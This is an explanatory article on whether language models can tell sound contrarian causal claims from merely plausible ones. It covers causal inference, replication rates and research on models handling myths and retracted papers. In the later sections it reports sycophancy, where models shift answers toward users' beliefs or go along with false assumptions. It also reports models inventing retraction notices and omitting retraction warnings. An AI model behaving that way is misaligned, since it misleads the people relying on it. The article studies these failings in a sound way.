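# Can language models tell sound contrarian causal claims from merely plausible ones?

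## What makes a surprising causal claim sound?

A causal claim says that one thing brings about another, for example that an extra year of school raises pay, that a higher minimum wage costs jobs, or that a glass of wine with dinner lengthens life. Popular social science writers favour surprising causal claims. Some of these have good evidence behind them, some failed when other researchers tested them again, and some are still in dispute. Many people now ask about them using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models easily produce fluent answers, but to answer reliably they must separate claims backed by good evidence from claims that only sound right.

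These claims usually reach the public as stories that describe a mechanism by which one thing causes another. A claim is sound if the evidence available at the time is strong enough to justify believing it, so an unsound claim may still turn out to be true.

### Four ways to get a convincing false story

The claim that wine lengthens Anna's life means that she would have died sooner without it, with everything else about her unchanged. Nobody can observe Anna both with and without wine, so researchers compare drinkers with non-drinkers. The comparison works only if the non-drinkers show what would have happened to the drinkers without wine. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation to distinguish such comparisons from causal claims. Ordinary data contain only P(long life | wine), the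 probability of a long life among people who happen to drink wine. A causal claim is about P(long life | do(wine)), the probability if someone made people drink wine regardless of income, health and whatever else normally decides who drinks.

For decades, studies that tracked large groups of people found that moderate drinkers outlived abstainers. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) pooled 107 such studies with more than 4.8 million participants. Before any adjustment, people who drank a little (under 25 grams of alcohol a day, about two standard Canadian drinks) had a 15% lower risk of death than abstainers. Several faults in a study can produce this difference even if alcohol has no effect on the risk of death.

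One alternative explanation is confounding, in which a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. Light and moderate drinkers have better dental hygiene, better diets and higher incomes than abstainers. Drinking doesn't improve dental hygiene, so that gap suggests broader differences in money and habits, which could lengthen drinkers' lives even if alcohol doesn't.

In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early stage of it, changes the supposed cause. Many people stop drinking because they are ill, and a study that counts these "sick quitters" as abstainers makes abstinence look more dangerous than it is. Only 21 of the 107 studies excluded both former and occasional drinkers from the comparison group. In those 21, drinkers of all levels taken together had a 19% higher risk of death than abstainers. In the 50 studies that included both groups, this difference disappeared.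 *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations* (Topiwala, Levey and colleagues, 2026) found that among 559,559 American and British adults, light drinkers had less dementia than non-drinkers. But in the American records, which tracked drinking over time, people who went on to develop dementia had cut down more than the others beforehand, possibly because their memory was failing.

Selection bias can arise from who enters a study. A study that enrols people at 65 misses the drinkers who died at 58, so the drinkers it includes are the hardier ones. In an earlier analysis, Zhao's group found that drinkers appeared protected against fatal heart disease only in cohorts recruited at older ages. Cohorts recruited young and followed into old age showed no significant benefit.

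Flexible analysis can also mislead, even without a hidden factor, because the result can depend on the researcher's choices. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the biases above and for other features of the studies, the 15% reduction shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. With occasional drinkers instead of abstainers as the comparison group, it shrank to 3%, and an author who wanted a headline could have reported only the 15%.

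*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how far such freedom can go. It used real participants and standard statistics to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and the Beatles group was reported to be nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, with a p-value of .040. (A p-value below .05, the usual threshold for "statistical significance", means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty.) The paper's computer simulations show how easily ordinary choices in analysis produce such results. In pure noise, a researcher who tested once would find a significant effect 5% of the time. Checking the result and adding ten more observations per group if it was not significant raised that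 to 7.7%. Combining this with a choice of two outcome measures, optional controls for gender and the freedom to drop one of three conditions raised it to 60.7%.

Light drinking may still have a modest benefit, since the adjusted estimate of Zhao and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 15% reduction in risk to a 1% increase. The claim that wine lengthens life is unsound at present, but it has not been shown to be false.

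### How a study can isolate a cause

An identification strategy is the part of a study's design that lets it separate cause from association. The most direct is the randomised trial, which assigns the treatment at random. Both groups then have roughly the same mix of rich and poor, sick and well, so only the treatment or chance can explain a later difference between them.

Spanish researchers are running such a trial on alcohol. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to assign more than 10,000 regular drinkers aged 50 to 75 to four years of coaching towards either abstinence or moderate drinking with meals. By July 2025 they had recruited 7,903. No earlier trial has settled how moderate drinking affects health, and expert bodies still disagree. Even this trial will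 answer a narrower question, because it enrols only people who already drink and can coach them but not control what they drink.

For many social questions, researchers cannot assign people to groups at random, so they look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or policy has divided people almost randomly. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change over the same period in a similar group that it did not. This removes stable differences between the groups and any shock that hit both. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes the best-known case. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania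 and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees. Their inference assumes that employment in the two places would have followed the same trend without the increase.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes how much of the supposed cause people receive and affects the outcome in no other way, so researchers can use only the variation it produces. Topiwala and colleagues used genetic variants that incline people to drink more. Genes are fixed at conception, so later illness can't change them. In this analysis, the apparent benefit of light drinking disappeared and dementia risk rose steadily with consumption. The weakest assumption is that the variants affect dementia only through drinking, since a gene may have more than one effect. Martínez-González and colleagues cite the assumptions behind genetic studies of alcohol as one reason for a trial.

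Estimates made with instruments also apply only to a limited group of people. American children born early in the year could leave school with less education than classmates born later, and Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used this difference to estimate that an extra year of school raises earnings by 9%. The estimate holds for people who left school when the law allowed it, but we can learn little from it about those who were always going to university.

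A regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, who should be alike except for the treatment that the cutoff triggers. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, used the American legal drinking age as the cutoff and found that the death rate jumps by 9% at 21, mostly because of car accidents, alcohol-related deaths and suicides. This is strong evidence about the effect of alcohol on people around 21, but almost no evidence about the effect of drinking wine at 60.

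All four designs deal with confounding, reverse causation and selection, each under its own assumptions. None of them protects against flexible analysis, which was a problem in the Beatles study even though it was a randomised experiment. Researchers can guard against it by fixing their choices beforehand and disclosing them. Simmons and colleagues asked authors to set their stopping rule before collecting data and to report every variable and condition.

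### Surprise, mechanism and evidence

"Surprising" can mean contrarian or counterintuitive. A contrarian claim contradicts what most informed people or experts believe, while a counterintuitive one contradicts what a layperson would expect, whether or not experts accept it. Card and Krueger's result was contrarian when it appeared, because most economists then believed that higher minimum wages reduce employment. Many follow-up studies have since changed experts' views. According to the Nobel Prize summary, the negative effects are small, and much smaller than economists believed thirty years earlier. In that form the claim is no longer contrarian, though it can still surprise someone who assumes that more expensive labour must mean fewer jobs.

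The distinction between counterintuitive and contrarian claims matters when testing a language model. A model can get counterintuitive findings right by repeating expert opinion it learned from its training text. On a contrarian claim, repeating expert opinion gives the wrong answer whenever the experts are wrong, so the model has to weigh the evidence itself.

A plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for that weighing, because mechanisms are easy to think of. Before Card and Krueger, economists had a good one: a higher wage raises the cost of labour, so firms buy less of it. Afterwards they had others. Restaurants might pass the cost on in prices. Or a firm that dominates its local labour market may have been holding pay down, in which case a higher minimum draws more people into work and employment rises. Either result was consistent with theory, so economists needed data to choose between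 them. The wine story has mechanisms too. *Alcohol consumption*, a 2026 review, mentions antioxidants and benefits to the heart among the proposed explanations, but attributes most of the apparent benefit to the kind of people who drink lightly. A claim with no conceivable mechanism does deserve a lower starting probability, but having a mechanism doesn't replace a comparison that rules out the other explanations.

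Crossing surprise with soundness gives four cases.

| | Sound | Unsound at present |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | Moderate rises in the minimum wage cost few jobs (surprising to economists in the early 1990s) | Hearing a Beatles song makes people younger |
| **Expected** | An extra year of school raises pay | A daily glass of wine lengthens life |

A judge can err by believing a good story that is false or by dismissing a surprising claim that is true, and it is easy to reduce one error by increasing the other. Someone who accepts any claim with a good mechanism will believe the wine story, but distrusting all surprises would mean rejecting Card and Krueger's finding along with the Beatles one. So a score needs to include both sensitivity, the share of sound claims that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of unsound claims that the judge rejects. A model that called every claim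 false would have perfect specificity and zero sensitivity, yet it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of debunked findings.

### The arithmetic of surprise

Some distrust of surprising claims is rational, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this kind of reasoning to whole research fields. The calculation needs three numbers: the prior, or the probability that the claim is true before the study; the power, or the probability that the study detects an effect that exists; and the false-positive rate, or the probability that it "detects" one that does not. Then:

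P(true, given a significant result) = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

If 100 of 1,000 surprising claims are true (a prior of 10%), studies with 80% power will find a significant result for 80 of them. With a 5% false-positive rate, studies will also find a significant result for 45 of the 900 false claims. So 80 of the 125 claims with significant results, or 64%, are true.

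If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 20%, the false claims yield 180 significant results, and only 80 of the 260 in total, or 31%, are true. A rate of 20% lies between two that Simmons and colleagues found in simulations, where combining two kinds of flexibility gave 14.4% and combining three gave 30.9%. The same flexibility affects an expected claim much less. With a prior of 50%, the probability that a significant result is true falls from 94% to 80%.

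Replication, which means testing a published claim again with new data, can filter out most false findings. Suppose a second team tests all 260 significant findings with 90% power and no flexibility, so that the false-positive rate is back at 5%. The replication succeeds for 72 of the 80 true claims and 9 of the 180 false ones, so a surprising claim that replicates has an 89% chance of being true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this point about replication in reply to Ioannidis, whose pessimism about single findings they shared. If the replication fails, the surprising claim's chance of being true drops to about 4%, while an expected claim that started at 50% and went through the same sloppy first study still has about a 30% chance.

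These figures depend on the inputs, and nobody knows the prior probability that a surprising social science claim is true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics of Ioannidis have called his assumptions too pessimistic. The framework also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas real effects vary in size. For causal claims, a further limit is that the calculation guards against chance findings but not confounding. A confounded association will turn up again in new data, as the advantage of moderate drinkers did in study after study.

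### How often published claims replicate

The best current base rate comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% if each paper counts equally, however many of its claims they tested. For most of the remaining papers, the replications found no significant effect, and for about 10% they found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

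Effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% of papers across thirteen definitions of success. The sample consisted of positive quantitative findings, many of them neither causal nor surprising, so 55% is a starting point for a surprising causal claim and quite possibly too high.

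Reproduction is a different and easier test: redoing a published analysis on the same data. In SCORE's reproduction study, which Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises, 74% of the 143 papers tested gave at least approximately the original result, and 54% gave it precisely. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that the team assessed. A separate group gave the data from 100 papers to at least five independent analysts each and let them choose their own reasonable methods. Of those reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Successful reproduction rules out slips in the published calculation. It cannot show that the finding was more than a fluke in one sample, which is the job of replication. (SCORE also had people and machines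 predict the replication outcomes, and the people did better.)

A failed replication makes a claim less likely to be true but doesn't prove it false. A replication can miss a real effect by chance. Conditions may also have changed in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus, where it is unclear whether a team repeating the study today should use Obama or the current president. The replicators may also have made mistakes.

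True claims will also be counted as failures fairly often if their effects are smaller than originally reported. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original. But among studies whose results could be expressed as a correlation, the median sample was 545 observations, and a study of that size detects a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

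A claim can replicate even if its causal interpretation is wrong. An original study and its replication can share the same confounder or the same faulty measure, in which case the pattern appears in both and is misinterpreted in both. A model may therefore be good at judging whether a claim will replicate but bad at judging whether its causal interpretation is right, or the reverse.

### Scoring a judge who gives probabilities

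Since so much of this is uncertain, a good judge gives probabilities, and there are standard ways to grade them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true: of the claims a calibrated judge puts at 80%, about 80% hold up. Resolution is the degree to which the judge gives higher probabilities to claims that hold up than to claims that do not. The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose that five claims out of ten hold up:

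- Judge A says 50% for all ten. Calibration is perfect, resolution is nil, and the Brier score is 0.25.
- Judge B says 80% for five claims, of which four hold up, and 20% for the other five, of which one does. Calibration is again perfect, resolution is good, and the Brier score is 0.16.

If Judge B had sorted the claims the same way but said 100% and 0%, this overconfidence would have worsened the score to 0.20. A judge who knew only the overall replication rate for SCORE's 274 claims, and said 55% every time, would score 0.247. A model has to score below that before its forecasts count as evidence of any skill.

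A language model may also give different people different answers about the same claim because of sycophancy, the tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. A sycophantic model might give the wine claim a 30% chance of being true when asked neutrally, but 70% when the user mentions drinking a glass every night for their heart. The evidence is the same in both conversations, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Sycophancy can lead a model to endorse a weak claim when talking to an enthusiast or dismiss a sound one when talking to a sceptic.

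## Do models know how famous surprising findings have fared?

Other researchers have already retested the most famous surprising findings and published the results, so a model can answer correctly by recalling those results instead of weighing the evidence itself. It can still go wrong if its training data contained the original story far more often than the correction, or if it learned the correction but doesn't mention it.

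### Three failed findings and a failed debunking

In 2010 the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that two minutes of "power posing" changes a person's hormones and behaviour. They had 42 people hold either open or hunched postures. In the open group, testosterone rose, cortisol (a stress hormone) fell, and 86% took a small gamble, compared with 60% of the hunched group. Cuddy's 2012 talk on power posing became one of the most watched TED talks ever. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found no effect on either hormone or on risk-taking. Their participants did report feeling more powerful after the open poses, which supports part of the original claim. Carney wrote in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

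Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students who had to eat radishes instead of the chocolate cookies in front of them gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the cookies lasted about 19. A 2010 review of 198 tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Then 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on 2,141 people and in 2016 reported an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister objected that the procedure was a poor way to deplete self-control. But in 2021 a project led by his long-time collaborator Kathleen Vohs, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found an effect of only 0.06.

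Social priming is the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour without their noticing. In its best-known experiment, published in 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had 30 students unscramble sentences. For half of them the sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", and those students then took 8.28 seconds to walk down a short corridor, against 7.30 for the rest. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no difference. They could make the effect appear in a second experiment, but only when they had led the experimenters to expect slow walkers. That year the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman wrote an open letter which, as the blog post *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) recounts, called social priming the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research.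 (A simpler kind of priming, in which people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", is well established, so "priming failed" is too broad an answer.)

A year earlier, Kahneman had written in his best-seller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that "disbelief is not an option" about priming results. He also called the hot hand "a massive and widespread cognitive illusion". Evidence has since weakened for the priming results and strengthened for the hot hand.

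The hot hand is the idea that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested it in 1985. Of 100 fans they surveyed, 91 believed in it, yet the Philadelphia 76ers made 51% of their shots after a hit and 54% after a miss. In a controlled experiment, players at Cornell University made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. For three decades textbooks used the hot hand to show that people see patterns in randomness. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the standard calculation was biased against finding a hot hand.

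Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. For each possible sequence, we can calculate the share of flips right after a head that are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | undefined |

The average over the six sequences that have a share is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Yet across the whole table, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads, as expected from a fair coin. Averaging the shares gives too little weight to heads that come in clusters, because every sequence counts equally. HHH, which has two of those four heads, counts no more than HTT, whose only flip after a head is a tail.

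The same thing happens when researchers compute a hit rate for each player and then average across players. If someone always has a 50% chance of scoring, their hit rate over 100 shots will average about 46% after three hits and 54% after three misses. Without a hot hand, the gap should therefore have been about minus eight points, but the Cornell players' gap was slightly positive. After the correction, they were more than ten points more likely to score after three hits than after three misses. The size of the effect in real games is still uncertain because defenders crowd a player on a run. Fans may well exaggerate the effect.

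The hot hand is harder for a language model than the other three. Experts accepted the counterintuitive finding that the hot hand is an illusion, so for thirty years "the hot hand is real" was a contrarian claim. A model that repeats the textbooks will reject that claim, which now has good support. So will a model that has learned to favor whichever paper did the debunking, unless it has also learned that later work refuted that paper.

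### Why the original story may drown out the correction

Language models learn from text that probably repeats a famous finding more often than it reports the finding's failure. Newspapers contribute to this imbalance. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared medical findings covered by newspapers with later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Of the first studies on a question, 34% held up, compared with 56% of later studies. Journalists preferred the first studies, but never covered one that found nothing. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* found the same preference in coverage of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in the 1990s. Newspapers published 223 articles on the ten most publicised studies and 124 on the other 37. Later research refuted or weakened most of the top ten.

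Scholars also keep citing failed findings. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read later citations of the failed papers, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

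Other researchers dispute parts of this. Carol Ting, whose objection appears in the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), pointed out that the analysis treats every replication without a significant result as proof of a false positive, even though the organisers of the largest replication project had warned against doing so. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found practically no difference in citations between psychology papers that did and did not replicate, but the sample of 99 papers left a wide margin of error.

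Researchers also disagree about whether citations fall once a replication fails. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* looked at 95 replications and found little sign that citations adjusted. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated a drop of 5% to 9%, which it could not distinguish from zero, and found that fewer than 3% of articles citing the originals also cited the replication. These two studies and Arslan's analysis all rely on the same large 2015 project, so they are not three independent results. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate, and found an average decline of 14% over fourteen years that grew with time. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* studied four prominent findings that many laboratories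 had contradicted, and found only a small fall in favourable citations.

Clark and colleagues have the best evidence that psychology corrects itself, but by their estimate a paper that fails to replicate still keeps about 86% of the citations it would otherwise have received. A model trained on this literature could reasonably be expected to lean towards the original claims. Power posing and priming are likely exceptions, because a great many articles, podcasts and textbooks now describe them as failures. An obscure finding that failed in one replication doesn't get this coverage, so judging a model by the famous cases would probably overestimate what it knows about the rest.

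### What models answer when asked directly

Direct evidence on these cases is old and limited. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, includes a question about what law of human psychology Baumeister's ego depletion experiments establish. The reference answer is that they establish none, because they do not replicate. Similar questions cover Cuddy's power poses, Bargh's priming study and Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) and *Truth Forest* (2023) include early open models' answers to some of these questions. On power posing, ego depletion and priming, the answers repeated the original claims.

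Both papers then adjusted the models' internal activity as they answered, to make true statements more likely. The answers on ego depletion and power posing flipped, and the models now denied that the experiments had established any law or principle. These answers don't show whether the models already knew the correction, because a flat denial earns full marks on every question of this type and none of the new answers mentioned a failed replication. *Truth Forest*'s adjusted model also declined to say how common absolute pitch is, which looks more like general caution than recovered knowledge.

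Newer models may well pass these questions, but a pass would now be weak evidence of judgement. The questions and reference answers have been public for five years, so the answers may be in the models' training data (known as contamination), and a model could pass by recalling them.

No published study appears to have asked models which findings in a long list replicated and which did not. The closest, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), has models stand in for the participants of past studies, which tests prediction rather than knowledge. Evidence on what models know has to come from related topics, mainly popular myths and retracted papers.

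Models do fairly well at recognizing myths. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 statements from a well-known book of psychological myths were true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The comparison figures for humans were 51% and 63%.

All 50 statements count as false, however, so the test measures specificity but not sensitivity. Some of the reference answers are also questionable. For example, the book treats as a myth the claim that someone is more likely to help in an emergency when more people are present. It bases this on the bystander effect, itself a famous surprising finding, in which each person is less likely to act when others are around. But in 2019 a team led by Richard Philpot examined security-camera footage of 219 public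 conflicts in three countries. Somebody intervened in nine out of ten, and the chance that at least one person would do so rose with the number present. The test would therefore mark a model wrong for calling the statement true, even though it may be true.

Models do not beat people on every set of myths. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared three models with human participants on 28 statements about autism. The models had an average error rate of 44.8%, and the participants 36.2%. GPT-4 had the lowest error rate of the three models, at 41.6%, and Gemini the highest, at 48.7%.

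### Retracted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, usually for misconduct or serious error. It is different from a failed replication. A plagiarised paper may report a true finding, and journals have never retracted the original papers on power posing, ego depletion and priming, despite failed replications. But retractions are public and dated, so they are a convenient way to test whether a model has learned of problems with a study.

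Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested what should have been an easy case, 161 retracted articles that had received exceptional attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, each article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it, why, and what the retraction notice said. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

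The correct answers were probably not lucky guesses, because all three models identified the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would have produced an expected overlap of about half an article. When the models gave reasons for a retraction, however, these were usually partly or wholly wrong. For one superconductivity paper, Gemma gave data fabrication as the reason, but the journal's notice gave other grounds. When the models answered no, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction. They seem to have relied only on the text in the prompt, without recalling anything about the article, so a different prompt might elicit more recall.

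To count false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals in different fields. Given the full text, the models wrongly identified an article as retracted in 55 cases, about 0.1% of usable answers, though nearly half the queries produced no usable answer. Given only titles and abstracts, they did so in 28 cases. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice with a journal name and grounds for withdrawal.

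Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most of a model's flags can be wrong, because retractions are rare. Suppose that journals have retracted one article in a thousand and that a model catches 18% of those. Among a million articles, it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Thelwall advises ignoring such flags.

In a follow-up, he asked the models whether the articles from the eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma answered yes for 97% to 100% of them, depending on the journal, GPT OSS for 58% to 95% and DeepSeek for 58% to 86%. When he spot-checked the alleged errors, he found that some were not errors and others were trivial. The same models had accepted nearly every paper when asked a different question, so neither set of answers shows much ability to tell good papers from bad ones.

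False alarms also become much more common when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, fifty were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers, against about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. An author's record is evidence about a paper, but here it led the chatbots to make false claims about papers whose status anyone can look up.

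### Knowing about a failure without mentioning it

People usually ask chatbots for help that assumes a finding is true, and seldom ask whether it is. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025, *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*) tested the same three chatbots both ways on 20 myths about the brain and learning. The best known is that pupils learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory. In one version, the researchers asked whether the statement was correct. In the other, they asked for help as a teacher might, such as resource ideas for "my visual learners", and counted an error if the reply did not hint that the assumption was false. They put each question to each chatbot 14 times.

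| How the researchers asked | GPT-4o errors | DeepSeek-V3 errors | Gemini 2.0 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| A request that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| The same, plus "base your answer on scientific evidence" | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| The same, plus "correct unsupported assumptions" | 24% | 21% | 14% |

*The prompts are paraphrased.*

When asked directly, the chatbots did better than teachers, who in most earlier studies endorsed 40% to 60% of such myths. The chatbots also accepted between 83% and 94% of 16 true statements about the brain, so they were not simply rejecting everything. When a request assumed a myth was true, they failed to challenge it more than half the time. Adding one sentence to the request cut errors to the direct-question level or lower, so in many cases the models could identify the myth but did not do so unprompted.

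Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, but the chatbot may simply have taken the request literally and supplied the resources the teacher asked for. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because every teacher-style request rested on a false assumption, we also don't know whether the extra sentence would make a chatbot "correct" teachers whose assumptions are sound. A user who adds it to every question might get false assumptions corrected but sound ones wrongly disputed.

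It is at least as common for models not to mention retractions. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade the quality of 217 prominent articles 30 times each. Most of the articles had been retracted, and the others had been corrected or were under suspicion. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The team then asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true, and two-thirds of the answers were positive. GPT-4o mini may have lacked information about many of the retractions, since the models Thelwall tested later recognised few. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the small open model OLMo 3 answered confidently from research that later corrections had superseded.

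*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. The paper proposes a score for AI systems that write up research, equal to one minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. A system that cites 20 papers in support of its claims, one of them retracted and unflagged, gets 0.95. According to the paper, almost any system will score high on ordinary topics, where retractions are rare. The score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone topics.

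### What web search changes

A model that can search the web can look up a retraction instead of relying on its training. The librarian Aaron Tay tested this informally with two retracted papers from 2020, one whose retraction drew wide attention and one whose retraction went almost unnoticed. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* he reports that the "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web extensively, found both retractions. For the obscure paper, they found a single blog post. Specialised academic search tools did worse. One described the controversy over the famous paper but summarised the obscure one without any warning.

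*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in mid-2025, of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, mostly medical. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 papers, while three tools built for research never got all five right. In the overviews and article lists, the tools included retracted papers without warning for 2 to 8 of the 15. ChatGPT 5 scored well above Thelwall's offline models, but the papers, tasks and models all differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from search.

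Koopman and Zuccon isolated the effect of retrieved text by giving the same models each myth along with one passage from a large collection of web pages. The share of myths that Llama 4 endorsed fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini's share rose from 8% to 10%. When they instead supplied a passage written to support the myth, Llama 3.3 endorsed 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. For most of these models, then, search helps only if it finds the right page, and a search for power posing can return the TED talk as easily as the replication.

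A model may not warn users that a paper has been retracted, even when the paper itself says so. Tay uploaded a PDF of a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both summarised it without mentioning the retraction. He recommends that developers automatically check every paper against Retraction Watch's free database. That would work for retractions, but journals don't attach a notice to a paper that has only failed to replicate. To warn a user about ego depletion, a model has to find the replications, give them more weight than the original study, and mention them.

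## Can models predict which findings will replicate?

Nobody has retested most published findings, so a model usually has to predict whether a finding will replicate from the paper itself. DARPA set up its SCORE program partly to find out whether people or machines can do this. People did fairly well, but the program's automated systems did not. Newer systems have improved on those, but not reliably.

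### SCORE's human and machine forecasts

Two groups collected human forecasts. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a claim replicates. A trader who gives a claim a 70% chance will pay up to 70 cents for a contract, so the price serves as a probability. repliCATS relied on discussion. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, reports that small groups judged each claim in two rounds and that the researchers then combined the individual judgements using 38 formulas.

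*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked prediction markets and discussion groups against 37 replications. The markets were right about 73% of the claims and the groups about 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76. (AUC is the chance of scoring a randomly chosen claim that replicated above a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.) The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE, gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but it uses the best-performing metric for each method, which makes both look more accurate. The lower figures fit the earlier *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which found that prediction markets called 73% of 103 replications correctly.

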